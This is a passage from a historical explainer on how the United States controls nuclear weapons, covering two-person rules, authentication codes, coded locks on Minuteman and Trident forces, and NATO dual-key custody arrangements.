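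By November 1961 the Air Force was drafting safety and flexibility changes, and in December the Strategic Air Command was sending messages about the effect of the "Fletcher Committee Program Change". These papers show that the programme changed, but not that every recommendation was adopted. Some later equipment is consistent with the recommendations. For instance, the National Park Service records a launch enable panel on the deputy's console in later years, though by then the panel also required an unlock code.

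### Submarines

A submarine has no neighbouring crew to cast a second vote, so the people who share control are all on board. Knight-Boyle writes that the captain and the executive officer, who is second in command, open a safe to get the fire-control key. The launch itself reportedly takes four people: the captain, the navigation officer, the missile officer and the launch control officer. The executive officer is not among them, so five people may have some part in the launch.

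If all four must act and nobody can replace anyone who refuses, a launch from the submarine is much easier to stop than one from a Minuteman squadron. The table uses the same made-up refusal rates as before. For the last column, it assumes that each officer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being willing to join a launch without an order, and it leaves out codes, timers and vetoes.

| Arrangement | Valid launch succeeds, each refuses with probability 0.1 | Valid launch succeeds, each refuses with probability 0.5 | Chance of an unauthorised launch |
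|---|---|---|---|
| One crew of two, both must act | 81% | 25% | 1 in a million |
| Five crews of two, two crews must vote | 99.4% | 37% | 1 in 100 billion |
| Submarine, all four must act | 66% | 6% | 1 in a trillion |

The squadron is nearly as good as the submarine at preventing a wrongful launch and far better at carrying out a real order, because it has more crews than it needs. In practice, a captain could probably order someone else to replace a reluctant officer, which would raise the submarine's 66 percent chance of carrying out a real order.

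The figures in the last column deserve little trust. When Minuteman's engineers quoted similarly tiny odds of equipment failure, the committee replied that "probabilities that small have very little meaning". The chance that the designers had overlooked the worst failure was probably much greater. Odds calculated for four officers are also unreliable, because the officers live together under one captain and their willingness to act is hardly independent.

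More people on board would not help against a convincing false order. Blair reports that a Pentagon investigation in the 1990s found that hackers might be able to take over a radio station that transmits launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. The Navy then revised its procedures so that crews would not immediately carry out an unexpected launch order. The Air Force did not make this change for Minuteman crews, because their missiles might not survive a delay during a surprise attack, while a submarine hidden at sea can more safely wait and ask questions. Blair puts the time needed to fire at about twelve minutes for submarines and two for land-based missiles.

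### Bombers and single-seat fighters

A bomber carries several people, so they can share control of its weapons in flight. The Strategic Air Command began fitting a second release switch for this purpose in 1959. A single-seat fighter has no second person to confirm the pilot's actions after takeoff.

Rasimus (1999), a retired fighter pilot, explained in *Two man principle* how the United States applied the two-person rule to aircraft on nuclear alert. He was answering a question about the Jaguar, a British and French single-seat aircraft, in an online discussion group. A red line on the ground surrounded each loaded aircraft, and nobody could cross it without a partner. The pilot climbed the ladder with the crew chief in sight, while a security guard watched both of them from outside the line.

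If the alarm sounded, the pilot started the engine and waited for a message from the command post. A genuine release order suspended the two-person rule, and the pilot took off alone with the weapon. Without that order, the pilot lacked the codes to arm the bomb. He probably could not have left the alert area either, since the gates stayed shut and a fire engine or another large truck usually blocked the taxiway. Rasimus named the F-100 and the F-105 among the single-seat aircraft that stood this kind of alert, and he remembered no trouble with two-man control.

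This is one pilot's recollection, but it fits the purpose of the rule. After a valid release, the government wants the pilot to be able to act, and requiring a second person would rule out single-seat aircraft. The pilot could still attack the wrong place or ignore a recall, but one aircraft can do less damage than 50 missiles. Commanders can also try to recall an aircraft, which they cannot do with a ballistic missile after launch.

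### Maintenance and transport

Launch crews rarely go near a warhead, but technicians do, and during maintenance they may have to open or disconnect some of the equipment that normally prevents a launch. The 1961 committee noted that major accidents with weapon systems had happened most often during tests and exercises, when people had removed one or more safeguards. In the original Minuteman silos, anyone who entered to check the equipment first threw a switch that cut power to the igniter and the silo door, so the people at the missile could block a launch by the crew in the distant control centre.

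The committee found that the Air Force handled launch codes less consistently in the silos than in the control centres. It recommended that two people be present at every stage, from making the code equipment to installing and maintaining it. It also suggested sending several guards with each maintenance team, so that misuse would take at least three people working together.

A warhead has no permanent fence around it on the road between storage and silo, so the convoy has to bring its protection along. The Air Force's safety group told the committee that it was worried about security on this journey. Two drivers who know nothing about the warhead would not count as a two-person team.

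## What do authentication codes and coded locks add to the second person?

Watching each other doesn't help two officers tell whether an order is real, and they might agree to fire without one. Authentication codes help them check where an order came from. Enabling codes, which unlock a missile or warhead, help prevent them from firing without an order, as long as somebody else holds the codes.

### From the president's card to the missile

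The president carries a plastic card about the size of an index card, nicknamed the biscuit. A machine at the National Security Agency generates the random code printed on it. According to Knight-Boyle, the president uses this code to prove his identity to a military command centre, normally the one in the Pentagon. The code does not unlock any weapon. Once the officers there accept that they are talking to the president, they turn the order into an emergency action message and send it to the crews.

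The crews check that message against a different code. In Arms Control Wonk's *Biscuits, Cookies, and Nuclear Bombs* (2010), Jeffrey Lewis quotes an account of how this works on Trident missile submarines. A machine stamps the same letters and numbers on two plastic cards and seals each card in metal foil, so that no person sees the code. One card goes aboard the submarine, and Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, keeps the other. To send an order, Strategic Command's officers break open their card and copy its code into the message. The submarine's officers then open their card, called a sealed authenticator, and compare its code with the one in the message.

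Lewis thought it made sense for the president's code to differ from the crews' codes. If they were the same, a local commander could compromise the whole system by opening his own card. He also saw sense in having two people compare the codes by eye, because hackers might get into a computer that compared them.

A crew cannot confirm for itself that the president gave the order, because a matching code shows only that whoever wrote the message had access to the twin card. Lewis accepted that a group of senior officials could therefore exceed their authority and order a strike without the president, though he found a conspiracy on that scale "virtually unthinkable".

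| Code or message | Who checks it | What a successful check shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's card | Officers at the command centre | The caller has the president's code | Whether the decision is wise, lawful or based on true information |
| Format of the emergency action message | The crew | The message is complete and decodes into a usable plan | Who wrote it |
| Sealed authenticator | Two members of the crew | The writer had access to the matching card | Whether the president gave the order, and whether anyone meant to send it |
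| Enabling code | The lock on the missile, warhead or safe | The person entering the code has the right one | How that person got it |

Submarine officers also had to judge whether a message ordering the release of nuclear weapons made sense in the circumstances. The Naval Submarine League's *Crimson Tide*, an article by the retired Navy captain Mel Lyman about errors in the film of that name, lists this test among those used before October 1997. The message also had to have exactly the right format, decode properly and match the sealed authenticator. The captain then announced over the ship's loudspeakers that the release of nuclear weapons had been directed, and the executive officer made a similar announcement on a separate telephone system. The weapons crew needed to hear both. Exercises use different words, so nobody hears that announcement in a drill.

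The only test that could expose an authentic but absurd order is whether it fits the circumstances, and that depends on the officers' judgement. Lewis and Tertrais mention a submarine captain who said he would insist on confirmation and a justification if a launch order came in peacetime. Codes could help confirm the order but could not provide the justification.

### Mislaid cards

Presidents have reportedly lost track of the card at least three times. Jimmy Carter is rumoured to have sent it to the dry cleaner's in a suit. After a gunman shot Ronald Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card inside, and Knight-Boyle writes that the FBI recovered it from a hospital bin.

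In the strangest case, Bill Clinton reportedly mislaid the card for several months in 2000. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Real Story of the “Football” That Follows the President Everywhere* repeats this claim by General Hugh Shelton, then the country's most senior military officer. A former military aide, Robert Patterson, told a similar story but dated it to January 1998. Lewis noted that Shelton blamed an aide for the loss, and doubted that either man's account was right in every detail. Knight-Boyle says the National Security Agency generates a new code every day. If presidents had received a new card that often in Clinton's time, a loss could hardly have gone unnoticed for months, so the cards probably changed less often then, or the people responsible for checking them did not look.

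The president usually carries the card separately from the "football", the briefcase of strike options that an aide keeps nearby, though a former White House official's 1980 list of the briefcase's contents, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, included the card. Keeping the two apart prevents someone who steals the briefcase from also getting the president's code, but a card carried in a pocket can be lost.

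Shelton thought losing the card would have made retaliation impossible. Lewis disagreed, since the agency can issue a replacement and the officers at Strategic Command hold the codes that the crews need. Those officers could physically send an order, but without the president's code they would be very hard to persuade that it was lawful. A lost card therefore mainly threatens the "always" side of the always/never dilemma, since a stranger who found it would still have to reach the command centre and pass for the president.

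### The broadcast of February 1971

A mistaken message can also carry a genuine code, as one did on a civilian warning system in 1971. The Emergency Broadcast System let the president interrupt radio and television stations across the United States. *For 40 Minutes in 1971, It Seemed the End Was Near* (Blakemore, 2017) reports that on Saturday 20 February, an operator at the warning centre inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado loaded the wrong tape for the weekly test. Teleprinters at the stations printed an order in the president's name to stop normal broadcasting at once. The order included the word "hatefulness", which matched the broadcasters' authenticator for that day.

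The centre's staff realised what had happened but could not find the code word needed to cancel the alert. They tried six times without it and failed each time. More than 40 minutes passed before they sent a cancellation with the right word, "impish". A Minuteman crew acting on a mistaken order would have fired long before then.

The code word on the tape correctly showed where the message came from, but not whether the operator had meant to send it. Requiring a second code word to cancel a message is meant to stop an enemy from cancelling a real warning, but it equally protects a message sent by mistake, and here it made the error harder to correct.

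Some of the stations read the announcement and went off the air, while others went off the air without daring to read it. Some did not notice the message until after the cancellation. The WTIC Alumni Site, run for former staff of a Connecticut station, says WTIC verified that the alert was an error and continued its normal programmes, even though the code was valid.

Procedures from a few years later relied less on the code word. The Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *EBS Activation and Termination Procedures* include a reminder to the operator to check the tape. The routine weekly test message contained no authenticator word. The sending centre also had to confirm the alert by telephone with the two main news agencies while the teleprinters were running. The call gave someone a chance to notice that the wrong message was going out, but it would not have helped if everyone at the centre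 had believed a false report of an attack.

### The disputed launch order on Okinawa

It is much less certain whether a fully authenticated launch order has ever gone out by mistake. *The Okinawa Missiles of October* (Tovish, 2015) presents the account of John Bordne, a young airman during the Cuban missile crisis on Okinawa, a Japanese island then under American occupation. Eight Air Force crews there each controlled four nuclear-armed Mace cruise missiles.

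Bordne said that early on 28 October 1962 a major read out a string of code at the end of a routine radio broadcast, and that all three parts matched the codes his crew held. Captain William Bassett, the senior launch officer on the shift, was suspicious because the alert level was still below the one at which such orders were supposed to come, and three of the crew's four targets were outside the Soviet Union. He asked for a repeat and got the same code. By Bordne's account, another officer was ready to launch, and Bassett ordered two armed airmen to shoot him if he tried without further authority. Bassett then telephoned the major and demanded either a higher alert level or an order to stand down, and the major sent the stand-down order.

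If Bordne's account is true, every authentication check passed, and officers prevented a launch only because the order didn't make sense to them. But the evidence is weak. Bordne heard only one side of the calls between launch officers. Stars and Stripes' *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch* reported that six other airmen from the Okinawa missile sites disputed the story and that Air Force historians had found no record of it. The Japanese news agency Kyodo had reported that an anonymous crew member confirmed the order. When Stars and Stripes found him, he said he had been in the power room and knew nothing of a launch order until Bordne told him about it decades later.

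George Mindling, a Mace veteran who had served in Germany and co-wrote a history of the missiles, found problems with the details. Mindling (2025), in *Near Nuclear Launch*, argued that:

- forces in the Pacific never went to DEFCON 2, the alert level that Bordne remembered;
- Mace missiles on alert were ready to launch whatever the DEFCON level, so it made no difference to them;
- crews had no launch keys or pouches and did not know their targets, according to Carlo Croce, a former launch officer on Okinawa;
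- nobody could have raised or lowered the 100-ton launch doors by hand.

Croce served there from 1965 to 1966, so he could not rule out that the procedures had been different in 1962. Mindling himself accepted that something unusual may have happened on the shift. The political scientist Scott Sagan told Stars and Stripes that the incident's absence from the unit's official history would not be strong evidence against it, because embarrassing events are sometimes covered up. That is a reason to keep looking for records, but attempts to corroborate Bordne's account have failed, and the incident as he described it probably did not happen.

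In an email that appeared with Tovish's article, Blair supported publishing the story and described two other mistaken orders. During the 1967 Middle East war, the crew of a nuclear-armed aircraft on a carrier received a real attack order instead of an exercise one, and the sealed authenticators exposed the mistake. In the early 1970s, Strategic Air Command's headquarters retransmitted an exercise launch order as a real one, and the format of the message exposed the mistake. Blair could vouch personally for the second case because the Air Force briefed Minuteman crews about it soon afterwards. These two cases are better evidence than the Okinawa story, and they suggest that the checks work well when a mistaken message lacks the right code or format.

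Mindling also wondered whether the Okinawa missiles had coded locks. President Kennedy's June 1962 order required them only on American nuclear weapons in Europe. If the missiles had no locks, a crew that believed a mistaken order would have faced no further technical barrier.

### How permissive action links work

The first permissive action links were mechanical combination locks. Some blocked part of the weapon's mechanism or firing circuit, and others kept people away from the control panel. Early versions used three numbers, but later ones used five so that two custodians could each know half the combination, with the middle number in common. This arrangement, called split knowledge, applies the two-person rule to knowing the combination rather than to being present.

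Splitting a combination in this way leaves each custodian with fewer numbers to guess. If each number is a single digit, a custodian who knows three of the five has only 100 combinations left to try, compared with 100,000 for a stranger. At ten seconds each, trying them all would take the custodian about 17 minutes and the stranger more than 11 days. The split therefore works only if someone is watching the custodian or the lock allows very few attempts.

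Electronic and electromechanical locks introduced that limit. Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) lists the categories below. It states that two different codes must be entered at the same time or close together, so that one person cannot arm the weapon.

| Category | Code length | Possible codes | Limited tries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 digits | 10,000 | None listed |
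| B | 4 digits | 10,000 | In later versions |
| C | 6 digits | 1 million | Yes |
| D | 6 digits, several codes | 1 million | Yes |
| F | 12 digits, several codes | 1 trillion | Yes |

With unlimited attempts at ten seconds each, someone could try every four-digit code in about 28 hours. If the lock stops accepting codes after, say, ten wrong entries, the chance of guessing right falls to 1 in 1,000 for four digits and 1 in 100,000 for six. But soldiers who mistype a genuine code too often under fire may also lock themselves out. With a longer code, the lock can allow a few mistakes and still keep the chance of a lucky guess tiny.

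Someone with tools might try to bypass the lock instead of guessing the code, so designers put parts of it deep inside the weapon, where a thief would struggle to reach them without wrecking other components. If somebody tampers with them, some modern weapons are also believed to destroy essential internal parts without causing a nuclear explosion. The details are secret. DoD's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996) describes such measures only as ways to "prevent or delay" unauthorised use. A delay helps only if guards arrive before it ends.

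Coded locks are easy to confuse with stronglinks, the mechanical switches that prevent accidental detonation. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, by Plummer and Greenwood, describes how stronglinks block the energy needed to fire a weapon until they receive a particular pattern, often of 24 pulses. A random series of 24 two-way choices would match the pattern about once in 17 million attempts, and most stronglinks jam after a single wrong attempt. Weapons generally have two stronglinks in series, built on different principles so that one cause is less likely to defeat both. A stronglink's pattern only has to be unlike anything a fire or short circuit might produce, but an enabling code also has to be secret because it is meant to stop a person.

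A permissive action link no longer stops the people at a weapon from using it once they have the code. An article in War on the Rocks notes that American safeguards focus on preventing unauthorised use before the president has authorised anything, and argues that the danger grows after a first limited strike. Category D locks can reduce this problem because they accept several different codes, so a headquarters can unlock some weapons without revealing a code that works on the rest.

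### The Minuteman codes set to zero

Comparing a message with a sealed card is a procedural check, so two officers who had agreed to launch on their own could skip it. If the launch also required an enabling code, they could not proceed without it. The code offers no such protection if it is in the room with them, as it was for Minuteman crews until 1977.

Blair says that the code was 00000000. Each launch centre had a panel with eight wheels for the digits, and the missiles would not accept a launch command until the crew had used the panel to enable them. The crew's checklist required them to confirm the zeros, and then one of them turned a switch by 45 degrees to unlock the missiles. Strategic Air Command had reportedly worried that crews might not receive real codes in time during a war.

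Blair had raised the matter in public years earlier, in *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004). He asked Robert McNamara what he had believed about the Minuteman locks as secretary of defense in the 1960s. As the title suggests, Blair's complaint was partly that the military had left civilian leaders with a false picture of the safeguards.

The Air Force denied the claim in a 2014 document for Congress, stating that a code of eight zeros had "never been used to enable or launch" a Minuteman missile. The document showed a panel set to a different sequence and described a procedure in which crews received the unlock code with their orders.

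Blair replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. A 1973 text says the wheels would be at 00000000 "under normal conditions", and its launch checklist has no step for entering anything else. The March 1978 manual adds a step for inserting an unlock code, the first mention of such a code in a series of manuals going back to 1962. The panel in the Air Force's document was the new model, which replaced the old one in 1977.

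The phrase "under normal conditions" allows for a different setting in war, and on that point Blair relied on the checklist and his own memory as a launch officer. The denial may also be true in a narrow sense, since no crew has ever launched a Minuteman in war. But the exact digits matter less than who knew them. Strategic Air Command's official history for 1977, which Blair quotes, says the change was meant to "eliminate the LCC's independent launch capability" (LCC stands for launch control centre). Blair is therefore very probably right that the lock would not have stopped a crew from launching without authority before then, which left only the second person and the crews in other centres to prevent it.

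### Why submarines waited until 1997

The Navy openly went without externally held codes for even longer. Its officers argued that a lock would be redundant because a submarine launch was so complicated and needed so many people. A submarine might also lose contact with headquarters, leaving a crew that needed an outside code unable to retaliate. Knight-Boyle notes that crews remained technically able to launch without contact until 1997.

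In 1992, after the end of the Cold War, a commission led by former ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick reviewed the safeguards on all American nuclear weapons. It recommended locking an essential part of the submarine launch system in a safe that the crew could not open until they received the combination from outside at the time of launch. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney ordered the change, and President Clinton later made it a presidential directive.

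The Navy chose the captain's key, which the crew had until then kept in a safe under two-person control. Lyman explains how the new arrangement, also known as the Trident coded control device, works:

1. A team on shore sets the combination of a new safe on the submarine. The team works in two groups, and each knows only half of the combination.
2. The captain's key stays in this safe on patrol.
3. When an emergency action message arrives, the crew uses a value in it to derive the combination.
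4. The crew opens the safe while other launch preparations continue, so the extra step does not delay the launch.

The safe has two locks with the same combination, and opening either lock opens the safe. If each lock independently had a 1-in-1,000 chance of jamming, both would jam once in a million times. The designers also had to avoid lengthening the emergency action message or altering equipment that Britain shares, since British submarines carry the same missile. The system went into full operation on 1 October 1997.

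Unlike a permissive action link, the device does not lock individual warheads or launchers. A crew could conceivably break into the safe or do without the key, but that would take more than agreeing to skip a step.

Lewis and Lyman understood the purpose of the change differently. On Arms Control Wonk, Lewis described it as a modest shift from ensuring that a captain could always fire towards preventing unauthorised use. Lyman wrote that the commission had dismissed the danger of a rogue crew as a fallacy. He thought one main benefit was giving the crew a second reason to believe an order. Whatever the commission's motives, the design serves both purposes. A crew that wants to launch without authority no longer has the key, and a crew that receives an order can check it against the sealed authenticator and then see whether the safe opens.

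These two confirmations are largely independent. Separate organisations create the two values, which reach the submarine by separate routes. A forger would have to obtain both. The values are kept together only at the top levels of command, so an order sent from there by mistake or because of a false warning could carry both.

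## Who controls American nuclear weapons assigned to NATO allies?

From the late 1950s, the United States supplied nuclear warheads for missiles and aircraft in Europe that belonged to its NATO allies and had allied crews. It did not want an ally to be able to fire these weapons alone, and several allies wanted the same assurance about the United States. The usual solution was a dual key, which requires two governments to act before anyone can use the weapon. On an American submarine, by contrast, everyone who holds a key or a code answers to the same president.

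### American possession, allied missiles

American law let the government sell missiles and aircraft to its allies, but the nuclear warheads had to stay in American possession unless fighting broke out. In December 1957 the NATO governments agreed to stockpile American warheads in Europe for allied forces to use in war. This gave each side a veto, according to Michaels's *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a history of how the alliance planned to decide on nuclear use. The United States could refuse to release the warheads, and the ally could refuse to let its forces use them. Some people worried that allied units might bypass their own governments' veto by obeying NATO's supreme commander in Europe, an American general, without asking those governments first.

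The agreements with individual countries gave little detail on how American possession would work in practice. According to a State Department memorandum of February 1961, the standard clause made the United States responsible for custody of the weapons and committed it to providing American personnel for the purpose, but did not define custody. The Atomic Energy Act offered no definition either, because it used the terms "possession" and "transfer" but never "custody".

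The simplest way to comply was to lock the warheads in a storage bunker under American guard until the president released them. This was too slow for missiles and aircraft that had to launch within minutes, so the armed forces began keeping some warheads attached to allied weapons in peacetime. The State Department called these weapons "mated". According to the memorandum, once officials had accepted mating in principle, they could hardly judge a particular arrangement without seeing it in person.

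### Thor and Jupiter

Thor was the best-known dual-key weapon. The Royal Air Force operated 60 of these missiles from sites in eastern England between 1958 and 1963, with American warheads. In outline, a launch would have gone like this:

1. The president and the prime minister speak to each other and reach a joint decision, as the two governments had agreed for American weapons with British bombers and missiles.
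2. Each government sends an order to its own officer at the launch site.
3. The British launch officer turns a key to start the countdown. The shelter over the missile rolls back, and the crew raises the missile and fuels it.
4. An American officer, who has authenticated the American order separately, turns a second key to arm the warhead.
5. The missile takes off about fifteen minutes after the countdown began.

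The two officers at a Thor site depended on separate chains of command, whereas both officers in a Minuteman launch centre receive the same message from the same headquarters. A forged or mistaken order in one country would therefore not have been enough to launch a Thor missile. A false warning that both governments believed could still have led to a launch.

The United States sent 30 Jupiter missiles, which were similar to Thor, to Italy and 15 to Turkey. The host country again provided the missile crew, and the Americans controlled the warhead. The Jupiters came under NATO's supreme commander, while Thor came under the British bomber force. Italy liked the arrangement enough to ask that it cover every nuclear weapon on Italian soil. American officials first offered vague wording about following NATO procedures, but Michaels reports that they gave way when the Italians would not accept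 it.

A dual key works well when an ally's government respects the agreement, but it offers much less protection against soldiers willing to use force, who can take the key from the American holding it.

### American bombs under allied aircraft

Aircraft on alert were harder to control. Allied squadrons normally kept four aircraft each ready for immediate take-off with American bombs attached. *Joint Chiefs of Staff Briefing NATO Nuclear Capabilities and Problem Areas* (Lemnitzer, 1962) listed 17 allied squadrons with a strike role, which in NATO usage means a nuclear one. If each had kept four aircraft on alert, 68 would have been carrying American bombs. The real number was probably lower, because the United States did not supply bombs for Turkish strike aircraft.

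The allied aircraft had no equivalent of the American officer's key at a Thor site. Their pilots were also allied, and the American bombs were already loaded. Until the bombs had coded locks, American control depended on whether the Americans on the ground could stop an aircraft that tried to take off without permission. Some American fighters also carried only a pilot, but that pilot answered to the government that owned the bomb.

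### The congressional inspection of 1960

In November and December 1960, five members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the nuclear programme, went to see how custody worked. Led by Representative Chet Holifield, they visited more than fifteen nuclear weapon installations in eight countries, from Britain to Turkey. Their advisers included Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory.

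Holifield sent the findings to the new president, John F. Kennedy, on 15 February 1961. In that letter the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (1961) warned of unauthorised use and accidental detonation under the "fictional" custody system then in force. Holifield later explained that the United States technically had custody but for practical purposes had handed the weapons to friendly nations, leaving "just a token custody".

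Holifield particularly feared spying and sabotage in countries with unstable governments or strong communist movements. He also feared that local officers might seize the weapons, which he called "a Colonel's Revolt". He raised the issue again in September 1962, a few weeks after gunmen shot at President Charles de Gaulle's car. He thought that de Gaulle's personal prestige was almost all that held France together, and that nobody knew who might come to power after him.

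The inspectors were not neutral, because the committee had been arguing with the executive branch since January 1960, when it objected to a plan to put American warheads on British fighters for air defence. It also resented that the Defense Department had made such arrangements without telling Congress. But other evidence supports its central complaint. The State Department had negotiated the agreements with allies without seeing the technical custody arrangements, which the Defense Department did not send over until 30 January 1961. In the summer of 1960 a State Department official set out to visit typical sites but got only as far as Paris, because General Lauris Norstad, the supreme commander, objected. Meanwhile, the United States had assured the Soviet Union that it kept "exclusive custody" of the weapons.

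The committee recommended security measures such as posting at least two American guards with every weapon in transit, whatever the host government provided, and keeping separate American vehicles for moving warheads out in an emergency. It opposed building the Jupiter sites in Turkey and suggested using missile submarines instead. It also set out six options for custody, which ranged from complete American possession to handing weapons over to individual allies and included keeping the existing fiction.

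Agnew's proposal had the most lasting effect. He suggested an electronic device on the weapon, with the master control in American hands. Fred Iklé had argued in 1958 for locks inside warheads, but the inspection gave the idea a specific purpose and powerful sponsors. A member of the Atomic Energy Commission had travelled with the group, and by Holifield's account the laboratories started work on the device soon after they returned. The lock would need a code that the American guard had never known, so a rebellious colonel could not get it by overpowering him, as he could a key.

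### Kennedy's order of June 1962

Kennedy's administration largely stopped sending warheads to Europe for allied forces while it studied the problem. About 500 were already there. On 1 May 1962, officials told the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that Kennedy had decided to resume the shipments. *White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy* (1962) gives a total of about 1,580 warheads for allied forces by July. Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, said that the United States had sold its allies the delivery systems and now had to honour the commitment. He conceded that this was putting the cart before the horse.

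The new warheads would be deployed without waiting for locks. Kennedy had ordered that Jupiter missiles get locks first, but the work would start that summer at the earliest. One of the committee's staff asked whether the government would publicise how custody worked on alert aircraft. Officials replied that it had done so in general terms, and that more detail would be undesirable until "by means of the permissive link we have made US custody more effective", which came close to admitting that the committee had been right. ("Permissive link" was an early name for the permissive action link.)

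Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, set out the choices in a memorandum of 29 May. It accompanies the order itself in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Wiesner listed four things that a lock might be for, each technically harder than the one before:

1. stopping a single mentally disturbed person;
2. meeting the legal and political requirements of American control;
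3. preventing unauthorised use by American or allied forces in a crisis or in battle;
4. making weapons useless to an organised group or a foreign power that had seized them.

He thought existing safeguards already partly met the first aim, and that the new locks would add "probably decisive" protection there. They would also deter unauthorised use in a crisis. But they could not fully achieve the fourth aim until engineers found a way to make a weapon destroy itself if someone tried to bypass the lock.

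The hardware was therefore least effective against the danger that worried Holifield most. It was better at stopping one unstable person or a frightened unit, and those problems could arise in American forces as easily as in allied ones. Wiesner's five options differed mainly in how many weapons they covered.

| Option | Weapons that would get locks | Estimated completion | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
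| I | Jupiter warheads and bombs for allied alert aircraft | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except British forces based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| III | All weapons for allied forces | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
| IV | As III, plus weapons for American forces assigned to NATO outside Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | As IV, plus American forces in Britain and carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

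On 6 June 1962 Kennedy chose the fifth option. His order, National Security Action Memorandum 160, required locks on all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, "for both non-U.S. and U.S. forces". Including the weapons for U.S. forces added about $13 million and eight months to the programme.

The order did not settle who would hold the codes. Wiesner noted that any level of command could keep them, down to the American custodian standing next to the weapon. If the custodian had the code, the weapon would be as ready as before, but a rebellious colonel could force him to reveal it. Moving the code to a distant headquarters removed that danger but made using the weapon depend on communications.

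### The hearing with General Lemnitzer

The committee discussed this problem with General Lyman Lemnitzer in a closed session on 18 September 1962. Lemnitzer was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, and was about to replace Norstad in Europe. According to the transcript, the committee supported locks in principle but thought the White House had gone too far (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962).

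Holifield said the committee wanted protection against saboteurs and seizure by foreigners. He argued that weapons on American ships did not face these dangers in the same way, and that locks there might needlessly obstruct or delay their use. The committee also wanted some operational experience before the government fitted locks to everything.

Part of the disagreement was over equal treatment. Kennedy's advisers held that American and allied forces should follow uniform rules, partly to avoid offending allies. The government had already done this with hydrogen bombs, taking them off American alert aircraft after deciding not to put them on allied ones. Holifield thought equal treatment was wrong. Congress had required a review period for each agreement so that it could judge every country on its merits, and he saw no reason why Italy should get whatever Britain got.

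Lemnitzer accepted that locks were useful in some places. But the Joint Chiefs worried about moving too quickly and doubted whether weapons held only by American forces should have locks. Lemnitzer said that "we can be disarmed in effect" by a device hurried into service. If a nuclear explosion destroyed a headquarters, or communications failed, American troops might be unable to use their own weapons.

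Holifield had seen evidence for this. At one base the inspectors found that the staff relied on commercial and local telephone lines to reach Norstad in Paris. For example, if a code had to pass through three relay stations, each with a 90 percent chance of surviving an attack, it would get through about 73 percent of the time. A second chain of three stations would raise that to about 93 percent, provided one explosion could not destroy both chains. The committee had recommended a duplicate network, and Lemnitzer said new communications would be working within months. His staff was also tracing the route from headquarters to each weapon site and sending unannounced practice messages along it.

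The witness and the committee agreed on most points, and nobody at the hearing argued for the White House, but Wiesner's memorandum contains a good reply to Lemnitzer. Headquarters can send the code the same way it sends an order to fire. If it can send neither, an unlocked weapon is more useful than a locked one only when a local commander is prepared to fire without a fresh order. That might be legitimate under predelegation, which is advance permission for commanders to use nuclear weapons in stated circumstances. Michaels describes real confusion at the time about whether American commanders had such permission. If they did not, the lock would be preventing unauthorized use, as intended.

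Wiesner also suggested that headquarters could release the codes to American custodians early in a crisis. This would answer most of Lemnitzer's objection, but it would remove the protection when tired and frightened people were most likely to misuse a weapon.

Kennedy's advisers probably had the better argument about the weapons in American hands. A foreign coup was only one way to lose control of a bomb, and in 1958 an American sergeant had threatened to shoot at one. The committee was more convincing about the law. Holifield complained that the government was evading the rule on possession while most of Congress believed it was complying. If military needs required a different rule, he wanted Congress to change the law openly. Senator Wallace Bennett, who had been on the 1960 trip, added that local pressures could gradually weaken custody until it existed almost entirely on paper.

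By then, another inspection had found much better security at the allied sites, and the armed forces were choosing and training American custodians more carefully. The locks had not yet been installed. The Joint Chiefs had submitted an installation schedule in August, and the secretary of defense was still considering it.

### A key or a promise

Allies have had a say over American weapons in two ways. One is a physical veto, which lets a government stop a launch by withholding something essential, such as a key or a pilot. The other is an American promise to consult allies first, which depends on the president keeping the promise and having time to consult.

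Britain had both a physical check and a political one. A prime minister who objected to launching Thor missiles could order the British officer not to turn the key. For American bombers at British bases, the prime minister had only an understanding with the president that they would decide jointly. Americans flew the aircraft and held the bombs, so the United States could have broken the understanding without needing any British equipment, though the political damage would have been great.

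Promises to the rest of the alliance were weaker. In 1962 Washington agreed to consult the NATO council before using nuclear weapons anywhere in the world, "if time permits". The Athens Guidelines, which NATO ministers approved that May, distinguished three cases:

- after a Soviet nuclear attack, the chance to consult would be extremely limited;
- after a large attack with conventional weapons, the allies expected to consult;
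- after a smaller or more ambiguous attack, the council would discuss nuclear use before any decision.

Many allies accepted having no real veto over nuclear weapons because letting any of the fifteen members block their use would have weakened deterrence. West German officials feared that long discussions would let the fighting reach deep into Germany before NATO acted. Some Danish officials did not want a say at all, because the public would then press them to use it to oppose nuclear weapons.

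In 1963, the strategist Klaus Knorr suggested that five members control a proposed NATO missile force by majority vote in wartime. Three countries without nuclear weapons could then have outvoted the United States and Britain. Michaels calls the scheme scarcely credible. As long as Americans held the warheads and codes, the United States could have blocked a majority decision it opposed.

The choice between a dual key and a promise came up again in 1983, when American cruise missiles were about to arrive in Britain. Ministers decided not to ask for a dual key because they thought the request would suggest that Britain had lost confidence in the United States, and that Italy would want one too. A Senate committee later argued that host countries still had "an effective potential veto", because the launchers were supposed to leave their bases before firing and needed local help to do so. But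 the missiles could also be fired from inside the bases, so a host could block only the preferred launch procedure.

| Arrangement | Can the United States physically block use? | Can the ally physically block use? |
|---|---|---|
| Thor and Jupiter | Yes, with the warhead key | Yes, with the missile crew and launch key |
| Allied alert aircraft without coded locks | Only if guards stop the aircraft | Yes, by grounding its pilots |
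| Allied aircraft carrying locked bombs | Yes, by withholding the code | Yes, by grounding its pilots |
| American cruise missiles in Britain | Yes | Only partly, by keeping launchers on base |
| American aircraft at allied bases | Yes | No, short of obstructing the base |

### Nuclear sharing in 2026

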